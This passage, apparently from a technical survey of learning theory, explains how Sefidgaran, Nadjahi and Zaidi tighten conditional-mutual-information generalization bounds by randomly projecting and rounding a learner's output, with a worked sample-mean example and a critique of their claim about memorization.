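Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, argue that these lower bounds do not rule out the CMI approach as a whole. They compress the output w and use the CMI of the compressed version to bound the gap of w. To compress w, they project it onto a few random directions chosen independently of the data, round the resulting coordinates, and map them back to n dimensions. The expected gap of w is at most a CMI bound for the compressed version plus a distortion term, which covers any difference between the two expected gaps. The CMI bound also uses the mean squared loss difference instead of the range.

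A single random direction is enough to compress the sample mean. Let θ be a vector of n independent fair signs, and let a be the inner product of θ and w. The compression randomly rounds a up or down to a whole number, so that the rounded number averages a, and multiplies θ by it. The result averages exactly w over θ and the rounding, because the product of two different coordinates of θ averages zero and the square of any coordinate is 1. The gap is linear in w, so the compressed version has the same expected gap as the original, and the distortion is zero.

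For m = 100 and n = 6,400, the rounded number is 0 on about 92% of runs and +1 or −1 on the others, so it contains at most about half a bit of information. The theorem then bounds the gap by about 0.03. The true gap is 0.01, and the bound without the projection is 2.4.

Sefidgaran and colleagues obtain bounds of order 1/√m for the counterexamples of Attias and colleagues and of Livni. Their bound for linear predictors with nonconvex losses falls only as 1/m^(1/4). The method requires a suitable projection and rounding for each problem, and usually a separate argument, using standard concentration inequalities, that the distortion is small. In the linear examples, the 1/√m rate is also no better than the elementary bound that holds for every learner.

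They also conclude that memorization is not necessary for good generalization, because every learner has a compressed counterpart that does not memorize its data and has a comparable gap. This does not contradict the theorem of Attias and colleagues, which is about accuracy. A learner that ignores its data also has a small gap and memorizes nothing. In the example with one random direction, the compressed vector has length √n = 80 whenever the rounded number is not zero. Its average true error under the loss ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩ is about 255, while the excess error of the sample mean is 0.005. Other projections distort the hypothesis less. But by the lower bound on CMI, no learner that reveals much less than m bits, compressed or not, can be accurate on every distribution with the optimal number of examples.
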